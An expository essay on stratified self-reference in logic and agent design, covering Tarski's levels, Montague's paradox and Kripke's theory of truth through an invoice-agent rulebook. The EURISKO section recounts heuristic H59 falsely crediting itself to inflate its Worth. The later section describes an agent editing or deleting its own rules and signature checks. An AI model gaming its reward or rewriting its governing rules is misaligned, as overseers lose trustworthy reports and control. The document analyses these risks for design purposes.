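# Stratified self-reference: agents that can read their own rules but not rewrite them

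## Reading rules and revising them

Stratified self-reference is a way of designing languages, programs and agents so that they can describe their own rules without contradiction but cannot freely rewrite them. The designer sorts sentences, programs or rules into numbered levels and lets each one deal only with lower levels. Logicians introduced such levels in the early twentieth century to keep paradoxes out of set theory and the theory of truth. Programming-language researchers later used them in languages whose programs inspect and build other programs. Levels can also keep some rules out of reach of an agent that can edit its own code, a need that became clear early on in a program without levels.

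### EURISKO and heuristic H59

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived EURISKO in 1976 as a program that would make discoveries using rules of thumb. Its predecessor, AM, had started from set theory and reached prime numbers, but its useful discoveries then dwindled. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that AM's share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat concluded that AM's heuristics, the rules by which it combined and altered concepts, suited sets but not the arithmetic AM had built from them. AM could not change its heuristics, so in EURISKO Lenat stored each heuristic like any other concept, as a record with named slots, so that heuristics could operate on heuristics.

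In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat defended having no separate level for metarules: "There is no need to distinguish metarules from rules". He argued that a category was worth having only if it brought some advantage, and that one body of heuristics could apply to itself as well as to number theory or the design of war-game fleets. His log *Starting EURISKO* (1981) records an example from the night of 20 March 1981. A heuristic called H1 called for more specialised versions of any action that occasionally succeeds but mostly fails. H1's own record fitted that description, so the program applied H1 to itself, and within ten tasks it had five variants of H1. One variant differed only by a number in the code that prints a message. Another changed how conjectures were rated. Each concept had a slot called Worth, which held its usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1000, and the new formula averaged in the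 Worth of a sibling variant instead of H1's own. Worth was also a concept, with a Worth of 300, and the program made a variant of it with a Worth of 272.

H59 was one of the first heuristics that EURISKO synthesised. Its Worth climbed to 999, and Lenat could not at first see why. Close monitoring showed that whenever a new conjecture with high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO raised the Worth of rules that led to good discoveries, so H59 got credit for other rules' work. Johnson describes the same trick slightly differently, with H59 going through the most valuable concepts and writing its name in their "My Creator" slots.

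The obvious repair is a check that the named discoverer really made the discovery, but EURISKO's heuristics could have edited that check too. Lenat reports no heuristic that dismantled a safeguard, but he notes that the rules had access to everything, including any safeguard he might add. He settled on a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. The paper describes this repair in one sentence and does not list what the protected code contained. The source code may show this; it turned up in a Stanford archive in 2023 and runs again, according to White_Flame in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. The protected code presumably had to cover more than the formula for Worth, since by Lenat's account H59 left the formula alone and falsified the record that the formula relied on.

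Editable rules led to bugs as well as cheating. Lenat had also stored EURISKO's main control loop as a set of concepts, hoping the program would improve it. Every edit the program made to the loop introduced bugs, which he attributed to its poor grasp of programming. A rule may therefore need protection even from an agent that is only clumsy.

### Levels, quotation and two kinds of access

Suppose an agent pays invoices, and one of its rules is to pay anything under 500 euros without asking. That rule is at level 0. A second rule suspends any payment rule that has caused two duplicate payments, and it belongs at level 1 because it is about rules. When one level refers to or runs another, the first is the *metalevel* and the second is the *object level*. These terms are relative, so a level-2 rule about who may edit the suspension rule has level 1 as its object level.

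The suspension rule must mention the payment rule without applying it. It can do this with a *quotation*, which is a name for a sentence or program that lets another sentence or program mention it without asserting or running it. In Lisp, the language underneath EURISKO, `(+ 2 3)` evaluates to 5, while `(QUOTE (+ 2 3))` evaluates to a list of a plus sign and two numbers, which a program can measure, copy or take apart.

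*Reading* a rule means getting a description of it, and *revising* a rule means changing the rule that is in force. The invoice agent reads its rule when it reports that its limit is 500 euros. It revises the rule when it changes the limit to 5,000 and the next payment is processed under the new limit. Editing a copy without installing it is not revision. For example, EURISKO's variant of Worth was added to the knowledge base as a separate concept, beside the original. In programming, a 1993 definition by Bobrow, Gabriel and White, quoted in University of Bern lecture slides, uses *introspection* for a program's ability to observe and reason about its own state, and *intercession* for its ability to modify that state or alter its own interpretation. Many languages offer much more of one than the other. Java, often described as reflective, is only introspective according to LibreTexts' *Reflection*.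 EURISKO provided both everywhere, through a function GET that fetched a slot's contents and a function PUT that changed them.

*Stratification* requires every statement or program to refer only to levels below its own. The suspension rule may then act on the payment rule but not on itself or on other rules at level 1, and a rule like "suspend every faulty rule" must become "suspend every faulty rule at level 0". Lenat reports that EURISKO once grouped its metarules together on its own, and kept the grouping because metarules took much longer to run on rules than on ordinary concepts. Every metarule still ran at both levels, so the grouping was not stratification.

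Stratification is not always safer. In one experiment, EURISKO produced a heuristic that said all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. The heuristic was itself machine-made, and EURISKO happened to delete it among the first. In a stratified version, it would have been one level above the heuristics it targeted and could not have applied to itself, so it would have kept deleting the others until something at a higher level stopped it.

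### Self-reference from quotation and substitution

The older reason for levels is paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". If L is true, then what it states is correct, so L is not true. If L is not true, then what it states is again correct, so L is true. Self-reference doesn't always lead to contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives the example "This sentence contains four words", which is simply false. The reference can also be indirect. If the front of a postcard reads "The sentence on the back is true" and the back reads "The sentence on the front is false", the same contradiction follows in two steps.

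Banning the word "this" and sentence names like L does not prevent self-reference in a rich enough language. This follows from the *diagonal lemma*. Informally, for any property that such a language can express, some sentence of the language amounts to the claim that the sentence itself has that property.

The trick works in English. Take a phrase that contains the letter x, replace the x with the phrase's own quotation, and call the result the phrase's diagonalisation. Now start from this phrase:

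> the diagonalisation of x has fewer than thirty words

Its diagonalisation is:

> the diagonalisation of "the diagonalisation of x has fewer than thirty words" has fewer than thirty words

The second line is a complete sentence whose subject is the diagonalisation of the phrase in quotation marks. That diagonalisation is the second line itself, so the sentence is about its own length, and it is true because it has seventeen words. It does not contain "this" or a name for itself. Replacing "has fewer than thirty words" with "is not true" in both places produces the liar sentence again.

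Arithmetic can do the same with numbers in the role of quotations. Give every formula a code number. Putting a numeral into a formula is then a mechanical operation on codes, and arithmetic can describe it. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* needs little more than that:

1. Let A(y) express the property in question, and let S(x, n, y) hold when y is the code of what results from putting the numeral for n into the formula with code x.
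2. Let B(x) be the formula ∃y [A(y) ∧ S(x, x, y)]. In words: the formula with code x, once its own code goes into it, has property A.
3. B(x) has a code too. Call it k, put the numeral for k into B(x), and call the resulting sentence D.
4. D is the claim that the formula with code k, once k goes into it, has property A. The formula with code k is B(x), and B(x) with k put into it is D.

So any theory with enough arithmetic proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝), where ⌜D⌝ is the numeral for D's code.

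Programs can do it as well. This line of Python prints itself exactly:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The text between the outer quotation marks is a template. In it, `%r` marks where a quotation should go, and `%%` prints as a single `%`. The expression `s % s` inserts a quoted copy of the template into the template itself. The program never opens its own source file. An agent without access to its source file could therefore still carry a complete description of itself, if someone built it that way.

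An agent that inspects its own rules needs quotation and will almost certainly need substitution, and together these give it self-reference whether the designer wants it or not. A levelled language can still restrict which properties a sentence may ascribe to quoted sentences of its own level. The first property to restrict is truth, since Alfred Tarski proved that no language of this kind can define truth for its own sentences.

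### What a system modifies when it modifies itself

Revision needs finer distinctions than paradox does, because a good deal depends on which rule changes. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, sorts systems by the deepest thing that they alter:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the rules; the system only acts | An automaton with a fixed transition table |
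| Low-level rules | A network's parameters, under a fixed optimiser and a fixed loss function |
| Control rules, or the mechanism that makes modifications | A search over network structures, if the search is part of the system |
| The criterion that evaluates modifications | No uncontroversial artificial example |

EURISKO's variants of H1 and its failed edits to the control loop belong in the third row. If a variant of Worth had replaced the original as the measure of success, that change would belong in the fourth. H59 does not fit any row well. The criterion did not change, but it gave a wrong answer because its input was false. A designer who asks only which rules an agent can change would therefore miss H59.

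Koch treats depth as independent of self-knowledge. A system can change a deep rule without representing what it is changing, and it can represent a rule in detail without having the power to change it. These cases correspond closely to revising without reading and reading without revising. A stratified agent is supposed to fit the second case with respect to the levels above its own. It can get a description of the rules that govern it, but having the description doesn't let it change them.

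Koch also distinguishes the agent's access to its rules from the designer's. An engineer may be able to print and overwrite any weight in a network, while the network itself can do neither. The engineer's access is therefore no evidence that a model can read its own rules, and the engineer may edit a rule every week that the agent cannot change. In EURISKO, for example, Lenat could alter the protected code but the heuristics could not.

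Whether a system modifies *itself* also depends on where we draw its boundary. A language model does not change its weights in ordinary use. Fine-tuning changes them from outside, so Koch counts it as self-modification only if the system under study includes the training pipeline and whatever starts it. This matters in practice for levels, because an agent that cannot write to its weights directly but can submit training jobs still has an indirect way to change them, which a narrow boundary leaves out.

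Any definite choice between modifications needs a criterion that stays fixed while the choice is made. Koch's account requires only this, so the criterion used in one episode may be revised in the next. A stratified design also requires a *top level*, its highest level, which nothing inside the agent may revise in any episode.

### Two separate aims

Levels are meant to avoid paradox and to prevent unauthorised revision. People often discuss these aims together because the same picture of numbered layers illustrates both, but a design can achieve either one without the other. Lenat's protected code blocked revision but did nothing about self-reference, so a heuristic like H1 could still apply to itself. A rulebook in read-only memory is likewise safe from editing, but its line 12 can still read "The sentence on line 12 is not true". Conversely, a set of rules can avoid paradox because it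 is written in a levelled language, in which no sentence can refer to its own truth, and still be kept in a file that the agent has permission to overwrite or delete.

Paradox and unauthorised revision are also different kinds of failure. A paradox is a fault in what a language can express, and given some assumptions about the theory, a logician can prove from the grammar and axioms alone that there is none. Unauthorised revision happens in a running system, so ruling it out requires facts about permissions, memory and the people who hold the passwords, which a grammar does not contain.

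Most known ways to build levels come from three constructions. In Tarski's hierarchy of languages, each language lacks a truth predicate for its own sentences, but the next language up has one for them. Typed metalanguages are programming languages that record in a program's type which parts are quoted code and at what level, so the compiler can reject a program that mixes levels. A reflective tower is a stack of interpreters in which each runs the one below. The classic example is Brian Cantwell Smith's 3-Lisp. A program in the tower can change the interpreter that runs it, so a designer who wants reading without revising has to add guards.

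## Tarski's levels applied to an agent's rulebook

The invoice agent is a convenient test of how much Tarski's levels can do for a set of rules. Give it this rulebook:

| Rule | Level | Text |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0 | The agent may pay any invoice under 500 euros without asking. |
| R2 | 0 | The agent must ask the finance manager before it pays any other invoice. |
| R3 | 1 | A level-0 rule that has caused two duplicate payments does not bind. |
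| R4 | 1 | When two level-0 rules conflict, the more permissive one does not bind. |
| R5 | 2 | A level-1 rule binds only if the finance manager has signed it. |

R1 binds exactly when the agent may pay any invoice under 500 euros without asking. In general, a rule binds exactly when what it states is the case, so "binds" works for rules as "is true" works for sentences. Suppose someone adds a rule R6 that reads "This rule does not bind". Like the liar sentence, R6 leads to a contradiction, since it binds exactly when it does not.

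### The liar derivation and Tarski's theorem

Tarski held that an adequate truth predicate T must satisfy the following equivalence for every sentence φ of the language it describes:

φ ↔ T⌜φ⌝

Logicians call this schema T. One instance is that the agent must ask before paying a 700-euro invoice if and only if the sentence "The agent must ask before paying a 700-euro invoice" is true. Nobody would object to that. The trouble comes from accepting every instance in a language that also has quotation and substitution, because the diagonal lemma then supplies a liar sentence, λ:

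1. λ ↔ ¬T⌜λ⌝, by the diagonal lemma for the property "not true".
2. λ ↔ T⌜λ⌝, by schema T with λ in place of φ.
3. T⌜λ⌝ ↔ ¬T⌜λ⌝, from lines 1 and 2.

Line 3 is a contradiction, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. An agent that reasoned from such a theory could derive both permission to pay a 40,000-euro invoice and a ban on paying it.

Tarski's undefinability theorem, published in 1933, generalises this. Any theory that extends first-order arithmetic and contains schema T for all sentences of its own language is inconsistent. In a second version, which holds whatever the axioms, no formula in the language of arithmetic defines the set of code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kurt Gödel seems to have proved the theorem before Tarski did.

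The theorem leaves open that some other, richer language might define truth for arithmetic. Tarski's hierarchy uses that opening.

### One truth predicate for each level

Tarski's hierarchy starts with a language L0 that has no truth predicate. L1 contains everything in L0 plus a predicate T1, with an instance of schema T for each sentence of L0 and no others. L2 adds a predicate T2 that covers the sentences of L1, and so on.

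In L1, the liar derivation fails at line 2. Line 1 still works, because L1 contains arithmetic and the diagonal lemma therefore gives a sentence λ1 equivalent to ¬T1⌜λ1⌝. Line 2 needs schema T for λ1, but L1 has instances of the schema only for sentences of L0, and λ1 is not one because it contains T1. If T1 holds only of sentences of L0, it does not hold of λ1. λ1 is equivalent to that claim, so λ1 is true. L2 can express this as T2⌜λ1⌝, and no contradiction follows.

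A designer can also block the liar earlier, by making it impossible to write in the rulebook's grammar. To do this, the designer replaces "binds" with numbered versions. Binds₁ may stand only before the quotation of a level-0 rule or a variable that ranges over level-0 rules. For binds₂, the rules may be level 0 or 1. A rule's level is the highest number on any "binds" in it, or 0 if it has none. R3 and R4 use binds₁ and R5 uses binds₂, which gives the levels in the table.

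In one example of a legal inspection, the agent has paid a 180-euro toner invoice twice under R1, and later a 90-euro parking invoice twice. It takes the quotation of R1, looks R1 up in the payment log and counts two duplicates. From R3 it infers that R1 does not bind₁. Binds₁ satisfies its own version of schema T for level-0 rules, so the agent can also infer that it no longer has general permission to pay small invoices. During the inspection, the agent never applies R1 to an invoice, and the text of R1 does not change.

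The parser cannot assign R6 a level. If its "binds" is binds₁, then R6 is at level 1, but binds₁ does not apply to level-1 rules. Every other subscript fails for the same reason, so the parser rejects the rule. It also rejects a pair in which R7 reads "R8 does not bind" and R8 reads "R7 binds", since each would have to be at a higher level than the other.

The parser can only do this if rules refer to each other by names that it can look up. Suppose that line 6 of the file reads "The rule on line 6 does not bind₁". This sentence refers to itself only while it is on line 6. Even a cleverer parser could not catch every indirect description, because no program can decide in general whether a sentence refers to one that contains the forbidden predicate, as Halbach points out in *On the Benefits of a Reduction of Modal Predicates to Modal Operators*. The designer can instead use what made λ1 harmless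 and let binds₁ be false of everything that is not a level-0 rule. The sentence on line 6 is then true, though useless, because the rule it describes is a level-1 rule.

The hierarchy also needs a lowest level. Suppose the levels went down forever, and each one contained the sentence "All the sentences in this series at lower levels are untrue". No sentence in the series refers to itself. But if one of them were true, everything below it would be untrue, including the next one down. That next sentence would then be true, because everything below it is untrue, which is a contradiction. So none of them can be true. But if they are all untrue, each one correctly describes the sentences below it, so they are all true. Stephen Yablo constructed this paradox in 1985, originally with sentences that each refer to all the later ones. A finite rulebook always has a lowest level, so it avoids this paradox.

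### From truth to guarantee

An agent also has reason to ask what its rules guarantee. Let N⌜φ⌝ mean "my rules guarantee that φ". This is a weaker notion than truth. It may be true that a supplier sent the same invoice twice by mistake, but no rule guarantees it. Schema T therefore fails for N, and one might expect N to be safe. The logician Richard Montague proved in 1963 that it is not, given two principles:

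- *Factivity*: N⌜φ⌝ → φ, for every sentence φ. Whatever the rules guarantee is the case.
- *Necessitation*: from a proof of φ, the agent may infer N⌜φ⌝. The rules guarantee whatever the agent can prove.

In this form, Montague's theorem is that a theory is inconsistent if it extends basic arithmetic and has both principles for all sentences of its own language. The proof starts from a sentence K that is equivalent to "My rules do not guarantee K":

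1. K ↔ ¬N⌜K⌝, by the diagonal lemma.
2. N⌜K⌝ → K, by factivity.
3. N⌜K⌝ → ¬N⌜K⌝, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬N⌜K⌝, from line 3, since a claim that implies its own negation is false.
5. K, from lines 1 and 4.
6. N⌜K⌝, by necessitation from line 5.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. If the rules guaranteed K, then K would be true, and so the rules would not guarantee it. Therefore, the rules do not guarantee K. But this conclusion is K itself, and the agent has now proved it, so the rules do guarantee K.

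The inference from line 5 to line 6 applies necessitation to K, whose proof used factivity at line 2 and so already assumes that the rules are reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the theorem makes this assumption explicit by replacing the necessitation rule with three axiom schemas: the rules guarantee every instance of factivity, the theorems of arithmetic, and whatever follows from things they guarantee. That version takes sixteen lines because, after proving K, it has to repeat the same reasoning inside N.

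One way to avoid the paradox is therefore to keep factivity but weaken the agent's guarantee of it. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) proves that this restores consistency in a formal version of the paradox for knowledge, in a logic without the necessitation rule. The resulting agent has reliable rules but cannot treat every instance of their reliability as guaranteed by the rules themselves. Löb's theorem makes this limit stricter for proof. In 1960, John Myhill restricted necessitation to arithmetical sentences, which also blocks line 6, but *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) presents a further paradox that defeats his method.

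Levels block the argument at line 2, just as they blocked the liar paradox. Let N₁ obey factivity and necessitation for level-0 sentences only. The sentence K₁, which is equivalent to "My rules do not guarantee₁ K₁", contains N₁, so it belongs to level 1. Neither factivity nor necessitation therefore applies to it.

### Two predicates with separate levels

The levels have to cover all such predicates together. Suppose that the company's auditor has a second rulebook, and let P⌜φ⌝ mean "the auditor's rules guarantee that φ". Each rulebook follows Tarski's advice separately. N obeys factivity and necessitation only for sentences that do not contain N, and P obeys them only for sentences that do not contain P. Halbach gives an argument about necessity and a priori knowledge that works for this pair too. Take a sentence D that is equivalent to "The auditor's rules do not guarantee that my rules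 guarantee D":

1. D ↔ ¬P⌜N⌜D⌝⌝, by the diagonal lemma.
2. If P⌜N⌜D⌝⌝ holds, then factivity for P gives N⌜D⌝, factivity for N gives D, and line 1 gives ¬P⌜N⌜D⌝⌝. So ¬P⌜N⌜D⌝⌝.
3. D, from lines 1 and 2.
4. N⌜D⌝, by necessitation for N.
5. P⌜N⌜D⌝⌝, by necessitation for P, which contradicts line 2.

D and N⌜D⌝ satisfy both restrictions. D contains P but not N, because it refers to N⌜D⌝ by a code number instead of spelling it out. Likewise, N⌜D⌝ contains N but not P, because it refers to D by a code number.

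Halbach considers forbidding both predicates from applying to any sentence that contains either one, but objects that this would prevent anyone from stating how the two notions relate. A shared numbering is less restrictive, because P₂ could apply to sentences containing N₁, and the auditor could still vouch for what the agent's rules guarantee about payments. D cannot be placed in that numbering, since P would have to be above N and N above P. However, two teams that each design a sound set of levels cannot simply combine them, and any new predicate has to be fitted into the shared numbering.

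### Agents that store what they know as sentences

These results matter most for agents that store knowledge or rules as sentences and derive more with a theorem prover. Much of AI research once took this approach, and its researchers knew about the problem. The working note *axiomatizing knowledge using consistency* (October 1981), from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, lists as "desirable" axioms for knowledge that Montague and David Kaplan had proved inconsistent.

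Even an agent that would never think about K can arrive at a self-referential sentence while doing ordinary work. Bolander's (2003) doctoral thesis, *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, describes a robot that moves blocks around. Its knowledge base records where the black, dotted and white blocks are. A user asks it to put a striped block on the dotted one. To realize that it should ask where the striped block is, the robot has to notice that it knows nothing about a striped block. So it adds the sentence "I know nothing about the striped block" to its knowledge base. That sentence is itself about the striped block, so the robot now knows something about it. Given that whatever the robot knows is true, its knowledge base is inconsistent. The invoice agent could make the same mistake by concluding that its rules guarantee nothing about invoices in forints, if the rules are then supposed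 to guarantee that conclusion as well. Bolander avoids the striped-block contradiction with a more careful definition of "about", but the example shows that a designer cannot count on dangerous sentences looking odd.

Dropping factivity, so that an agent's beliefs may be false, does not help much. Richmond Thomason proved in 1980 that a similar contradiction arises for belief if the agent believes that its beliefs are correct, believes arithmetic and whatever follows from its beliefs, never believes both a sentence and its negation, and, whenever it believes something, believes that it does.

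Bolander adds a theorem about agents that read their own beliefs. It does not assume that the agent's beliefs are correct, or that the agent thinks they are. It assumes only that the beliefs include arithmetic, are closed under consequence and do not contradict each other. Such an agent cannot have *perfect introspection*, which means that if it believes something, it believes that it does, and if it does not believe something, it believes that it does not. To prove this, let β be equivalent to "I do not believe β". If an agent with perfect introspection believed β, it would believe that it did not believe β, since that follows from β. By introspection it would also believe that it did. Those beliefs contradict each other, so the agent does not believe β. By introspection it then believes that it does not believe β, and since this is equivalent to β, it also believes β, which is a contradiction.

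So an agent can have too much read access to itself even if it can't edit anything. But the theorem concerns what Bolander calls implicit knowledge or belief, which covers everything that follows from the stored sentences, rather than the explicit kind, which covers only the stored sentences themselves. A program that answers "Is this sentence in my file?" by searching the file checks only what is stored, so the theorem does not apply to it. The invoice agent can therefore print R1 to R5 safely, and it risks paradox only when it reasons about everything its rules imply, including what they imply about themselves.

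### Separate theories or fewer admissible sentences

In the early 1980s, Kurt Konolige used an arrangement close to Tarski's in his work on planning with several agents. He treated an agent's beliefs as a theory in an object language and reasoned about them in a separate metalanguage, with further languages for beliefs about beliefs. A planner could then reason about what another agent could deduce, without asserting those deductions itself. For the invoice agent, this would mean storing R1 and R2 in one theory, R3 and R4 in a second that contains quotations of R1 and R2, and R5 in a third.

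Donald Perlis preferred a single language with self-reference. For example, a reasonable agent should be able to believe that some of its beliefs are false, and this belief is about all its beliefs, including itself. So Perlis kept such sentences and looked for weaker principles about truth and belief. In *Languages with Self Reference II*, Perlis also disputed the usual lesson from Montague's theorem, that we should give up predicates like N in favour of modal logic.

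Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque (1986) kept the language and the principles but reduced the number of sentences to which the principles apply. In Bolander's version of their definition, the *regular* sentences are built up as follows:

1. A basic formula that does not contain N is regular.
2. Combining regular formulas with "not", "and" or "for every" gives a regular formula.
3. Putting N before the quotation of a regular formula gives a regular formula.

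N therefore always stands before a written-out quotation, never before a variable. The sentence K fails this test because the diagonal lemma builds it from a formula meaning "there is a sentence y such that y results from this substitution and my rules do not guarantee y", in which N stands before the variable y. Des Rivières and Levesque proved that Montague's axioms and Thomason's axioms are each consistent if they apply only to regular sentences. K remains in the language, but the agent has no instance of factivity for it.

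The test also excludes most useful rules about other rules. It allows "The rules guarantee that R1 applies to this invoice", but it excludes R3 if we treat "binds" as we treated N, because R3 is about every level-0 rule that meets a condition, and stating it takes a variable. An agent under this restriction could store R3 but could not use factivity to infer R3 from "My rules guarantee R3". Tarski's levels are less restrictive because they allow Binds₁ to stand before a variable, as long as the principles for it are limited to level 0.

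Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus (1998) extended the result to sentences that use special variables for sentences. Bolander objects that their consistency theorem, as stated, follows almost trivially from the earlier one, because the axioms don't require those variables to range over any sentences.

Bolander's own approach looks for self-reference directly, using a graph with a point for every sentence. Arrows run from each sentence to any sentence it refers to, to its immediate parts, and to its instances if it is a general claim. A sentence is self-referential if some path of arrows leads from it back to itself. The path for K goes from K to one of its instances, then to N⌜K⌝, and back to K. Using such graphs, Bolander proved that the principles stay consistent for considerably larger sets of sentences than the regular ones. The designer doesn't have to number anything in advance, but does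 have to prove something about the graph, whereas Tarski's method only requires checking the subscripts.

### Modal operators instead of quotation

Most researchers avoided quotation. In modal logic, "my rules guarantee that" is an *operator*, written □, which attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, whereas the predicate N attaches to a sentence's name. Ordinary propositional modal logic has no names for sentences, so it has no counterpart of the diagonal lemma. The operator versions of factivity and necessitation are consistent together and standard in textbooks.

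This notation creates levels automatically, because each □ in □□φ stands outside the sentence it applies to, and no sentence can be a proper part of itself. R6 has no translation because its formula would be infinitely long.

But R3 has no direct translation either. "Every level-0 rule with two duplicates does not bind" needs a variable that stands for rules, and □x is not grammatical when x stands for an object. Halbach's example, "All laws of physics are necessary", has the same problem. Halbach, Leitgeb and Welch therefore describe the expressive power of operators as severely restricted compared with that of predicates in *Possible-Worlds Semantics for Modal Notions Conceived as Predicates*.

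Operators are also too coarse for reading a rulebook. The standard semantics makes □φ true when φ holds in every situation the agent considers possible, so □ can't distinguish logically equivalent sentences. For example, "The agent may pay any invoice under 500 euros without asking" is equivalent to "There is no invoice under 500 euros that the agent may not pay without asking", but only one of these is in the file. A predicate on quotations can record which one.

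Halbach suggests combining operators with a single truth predicate, so that "All laws of physics are necessary" becomes "All laws of physics are necessarily true". The variable is then the argument of "true", and the necessity operator □ applies to a complete sentence. Paradoxes can still arise, but they all concern truth, so a designer has to solve them only once.

How safe operators are depends on what else the language contains. Perlis argues that modal logics are "on no firmer ground" once they have the same means of substitution as first-order languages. Bolander likewise notes that others have derived the inconsistencies for operators after adding ways to encode sentences and substitute into them. Parent (2016), in *A new modal liar*, argues that a liar-like paradox arises for operators even without the necessitation rule. *Montague's Theorem and Modal Logic* argues that Montague's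 theorem counts against predicates only given a further assumption that should not be taken for granted. The absence of quotation and substitution seems to protect modal logic, and a designer who puts them back needs levels or some other restriction again.

### Edits that the grammar accepts

All of these methods restrict sentences, but none stops an agent from changing the stored rules. Suppose the rulebook is a text file that the agent can write to, and the agent changes R3 to read "A level-0 rule that has caused two hundred duplicate payments does not bind". The new sentence contains binds₁ and nothing higher, so it is a valid level-1 rule and the parser accepts it. The rulebook would also remain grammatical if the agent deleted R3.

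The command that changes a rule need not be high-level either. The grammar assigns each sentence a level based on the predicates it contains. "Write this text to line 3 of the file" does not contain the word "binds", so it counts as level 0, even though it can alter a rule.

R5 requires the finance manager's signature on every level-1 rule, but this alone doesn't stop the agent from changing those rules. If the signature record reads only "R3: signed", an edited R3 keeps the old version's signature. A signature tied to the rule's exact text would expose the edit, but only if a program checks signatures before using a rule. The agent can also delete R5, because it is in the same file as the other rules.

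Bolander treats a knowledge base as a logical theory at each point in time, which may change as the agent learns. A consistency proof covers the rulebook at one moment. Even if the parser checks every later version for paradox, a version in which the agent has raised its own limit from 500 to 50,000 euros can pass. Preventing that change requires file permissions, or a program outside the agent's control that checks every write.

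## What a levelled language cannot say

Tarski's levels exclude the liar sentence from the invoice agent's rulebook, but they also exclude harmless sentences the agent would have good reason to use.

### Sentences without a level

The agent might want to assert "All my rules, at every level, are consistent with each other". If this means only that no contradiction follows from the rules, it is a claim about proofs, and arithmetic can express it at level 0. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, though, the agent cannot prove it from those same rules if they are consistent and include enough arithmetic. The sentence may also mean that all the rules bind together, and in that sense it has no level. Binds₃ covers R1 to R5, but a sentence that contains binds₃ is at level 3, so if the agent adopts that sentence as a rule, the sentence does not cover itself. A new sentence with binds₄ would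 cover that rule but would not cover itself either.

"Everything my overseer says is true" raises a different problem. The agent has to give "true" a higher number than any in the finance manager's statements, and it may not know those numbers. The manager may have said that the auditor's last email was true, and the level of that statement depends on the email. If the agent picks too low a number, its claim leaves out some of what the manager says. It could pick a high one, such as true₁₀₀₀, but the manager would then need true₁₀₀₁ to say whether the agent's claim is true, and the claim would not cover that statement.

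The agent also cannot make statements about the hierarchy as a whole, such as "No sentence at any level is both true and false". The next level up can express this for any one level, but the general version needs a truth predicate without a number, or a variable in place of the number, and the grammar has neither. *Complexity and Hierarchy in Truth Predicates* (Glanzberg, 2012) lists missing generalisations of this kind among the standard objections to hierarchies.

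Adding levels beyond the finite ones only postpones the difficulty. We can call the sentence "Invoice 12 is a duplicate" true₁, call the resulting sentence true₂, and continue forever. Each sentence in the series has a finite level, but the claim that they are all true needs a level above every finite one. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, complained that the existing literature had defined Tarski's hierarchy only for finite levels. Logicians now number the higher levels with *ordinals*, which continue the counting numbers past infinity, so that 0, 1, 2 and so on are followed by ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Every ordinal has a next one, and for any endless increasing series of ordinals there is a first ordinal larger than all of them. A truth predicate numbered ω covers all the finite levels but not the sentences that contain it, and the same problem recurs at every higher level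 because there is no last ordinal.

### Two components that audit each other

Kripke's best-known objection to fixed levels uses an example from the Watergate scandal, in which John Dean, the former White House counsel, testified against President Nixon. Suppose Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same of everything Dean says about it. Each means to include the other's statement. Each statement would then have to be at a higher level than the other, which is impossible.

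We can often still work out who is right. Suppose the company splits the invoice agent into two components, a payer and a checker, which file these reports on the same day:

- A, from the checker: "The parking invoice is a duplicate."
- B, from the payer: "I paid the toner invoice only once."
- C, from the payer: "None of the checker's reports today are true."
- D, from the checker: "None of the payer's reports today are true."

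The bank statement shows that the parking invoice is a duplicate and that the payer paid for the toner twice. So A is true and B is false. C is false because A is true. Both of the payer's reports are therefore false, which makes D true.

We had to settle C before D, so D behaves like the higher-level report. But suppose the bank statement had shown that A was false and B was true. D would be false because of B, and C would then be true, so C would behave like the higher-level report. The wording of C and D is the same in both cases, so no rule that assigns levels by wording can be right in both. Kripke concludes that a statement must be allowed to "seek its own level", depending on the facts.

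The facts can also make ordinary reports paradoxical. Suppose the checker's only report is "Most of the payer's reports today are false". The payer files five reports, of which two are true, two are false, and the fifth reads "Everything the checker reports today is true". If the checker's report is true, so is the payer's fifth, so only two of the five are false and the checker's report is false. If the checker's report is false, so is the fifth, so three of the five are false and the checker's report is true. But if one of the payer's two true reports had been false, the checker's report would have been true. A parser that reads only the reports cannot distinguish these cases. Kripke uses a similar example, with Nixon and a man named Jones, to argue that no syntactic or semantic test can filter out paradoxical sentences in advance.

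A defender of fixed levels can reply that most audits don't need sentences like C and D. The checker could limit itself to "None of the payer's level-0 reports today are true", which has an obvious level and cannot lead to paradox. The payer could then no longer dispute the checker's audit while the checker disputes the payer's reply. Whether that matters depends on how much the company relies on the two components to correct each other.

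### Truth values in stages

Kripke's alternative uses a single predicate "true" that may be undefined for some sentences. The construction adds truth values in stages:

1. At stage 0, "true" is undefined for every sentence. Some sentences still get a value, because they don't depend on it.
2. At each new stage, "true" holds of the sentences that were true at the previous stage and fails for those that were false. It stays undefined for the rest.
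3. At a stage such as ω, which has no stage immediately before it, "true" combines the results of all earlier stages.
4. The construction stops when a new stage changes nothing. This is a *fixed point*.

Compound sentences follow rules from the logician Stephen Kleene. "P or Q" is true if either part is true, even if the other is undefined, and false if both are false. A claim about every report is false if any instance is false, and true if all instances are true. In all other cases, these sentences are undefined. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves undefined sentences undefined.

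Here is what happens to the four reports, the liar sentence L ("L is not true") and the sentence "A or L", with a dash for undefined:

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | true | true |
| B | false | false | false | false |
| C | – | false | false | false |
| D | – | – | true | true |
| L | – | – | – | – |
| A or L | true | true | true | true |

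C gets its value at stage 1, because "true" now holds of A. D gets its value at stage 2, when "true" fails for both B and C. Kripke calls sentences that get a value in this way *grounded*, and defines a sentence's level as the first stage at which it has a value. So C has level 1 and D has level 2. With the opposite bank statement, their levels would be swapped.

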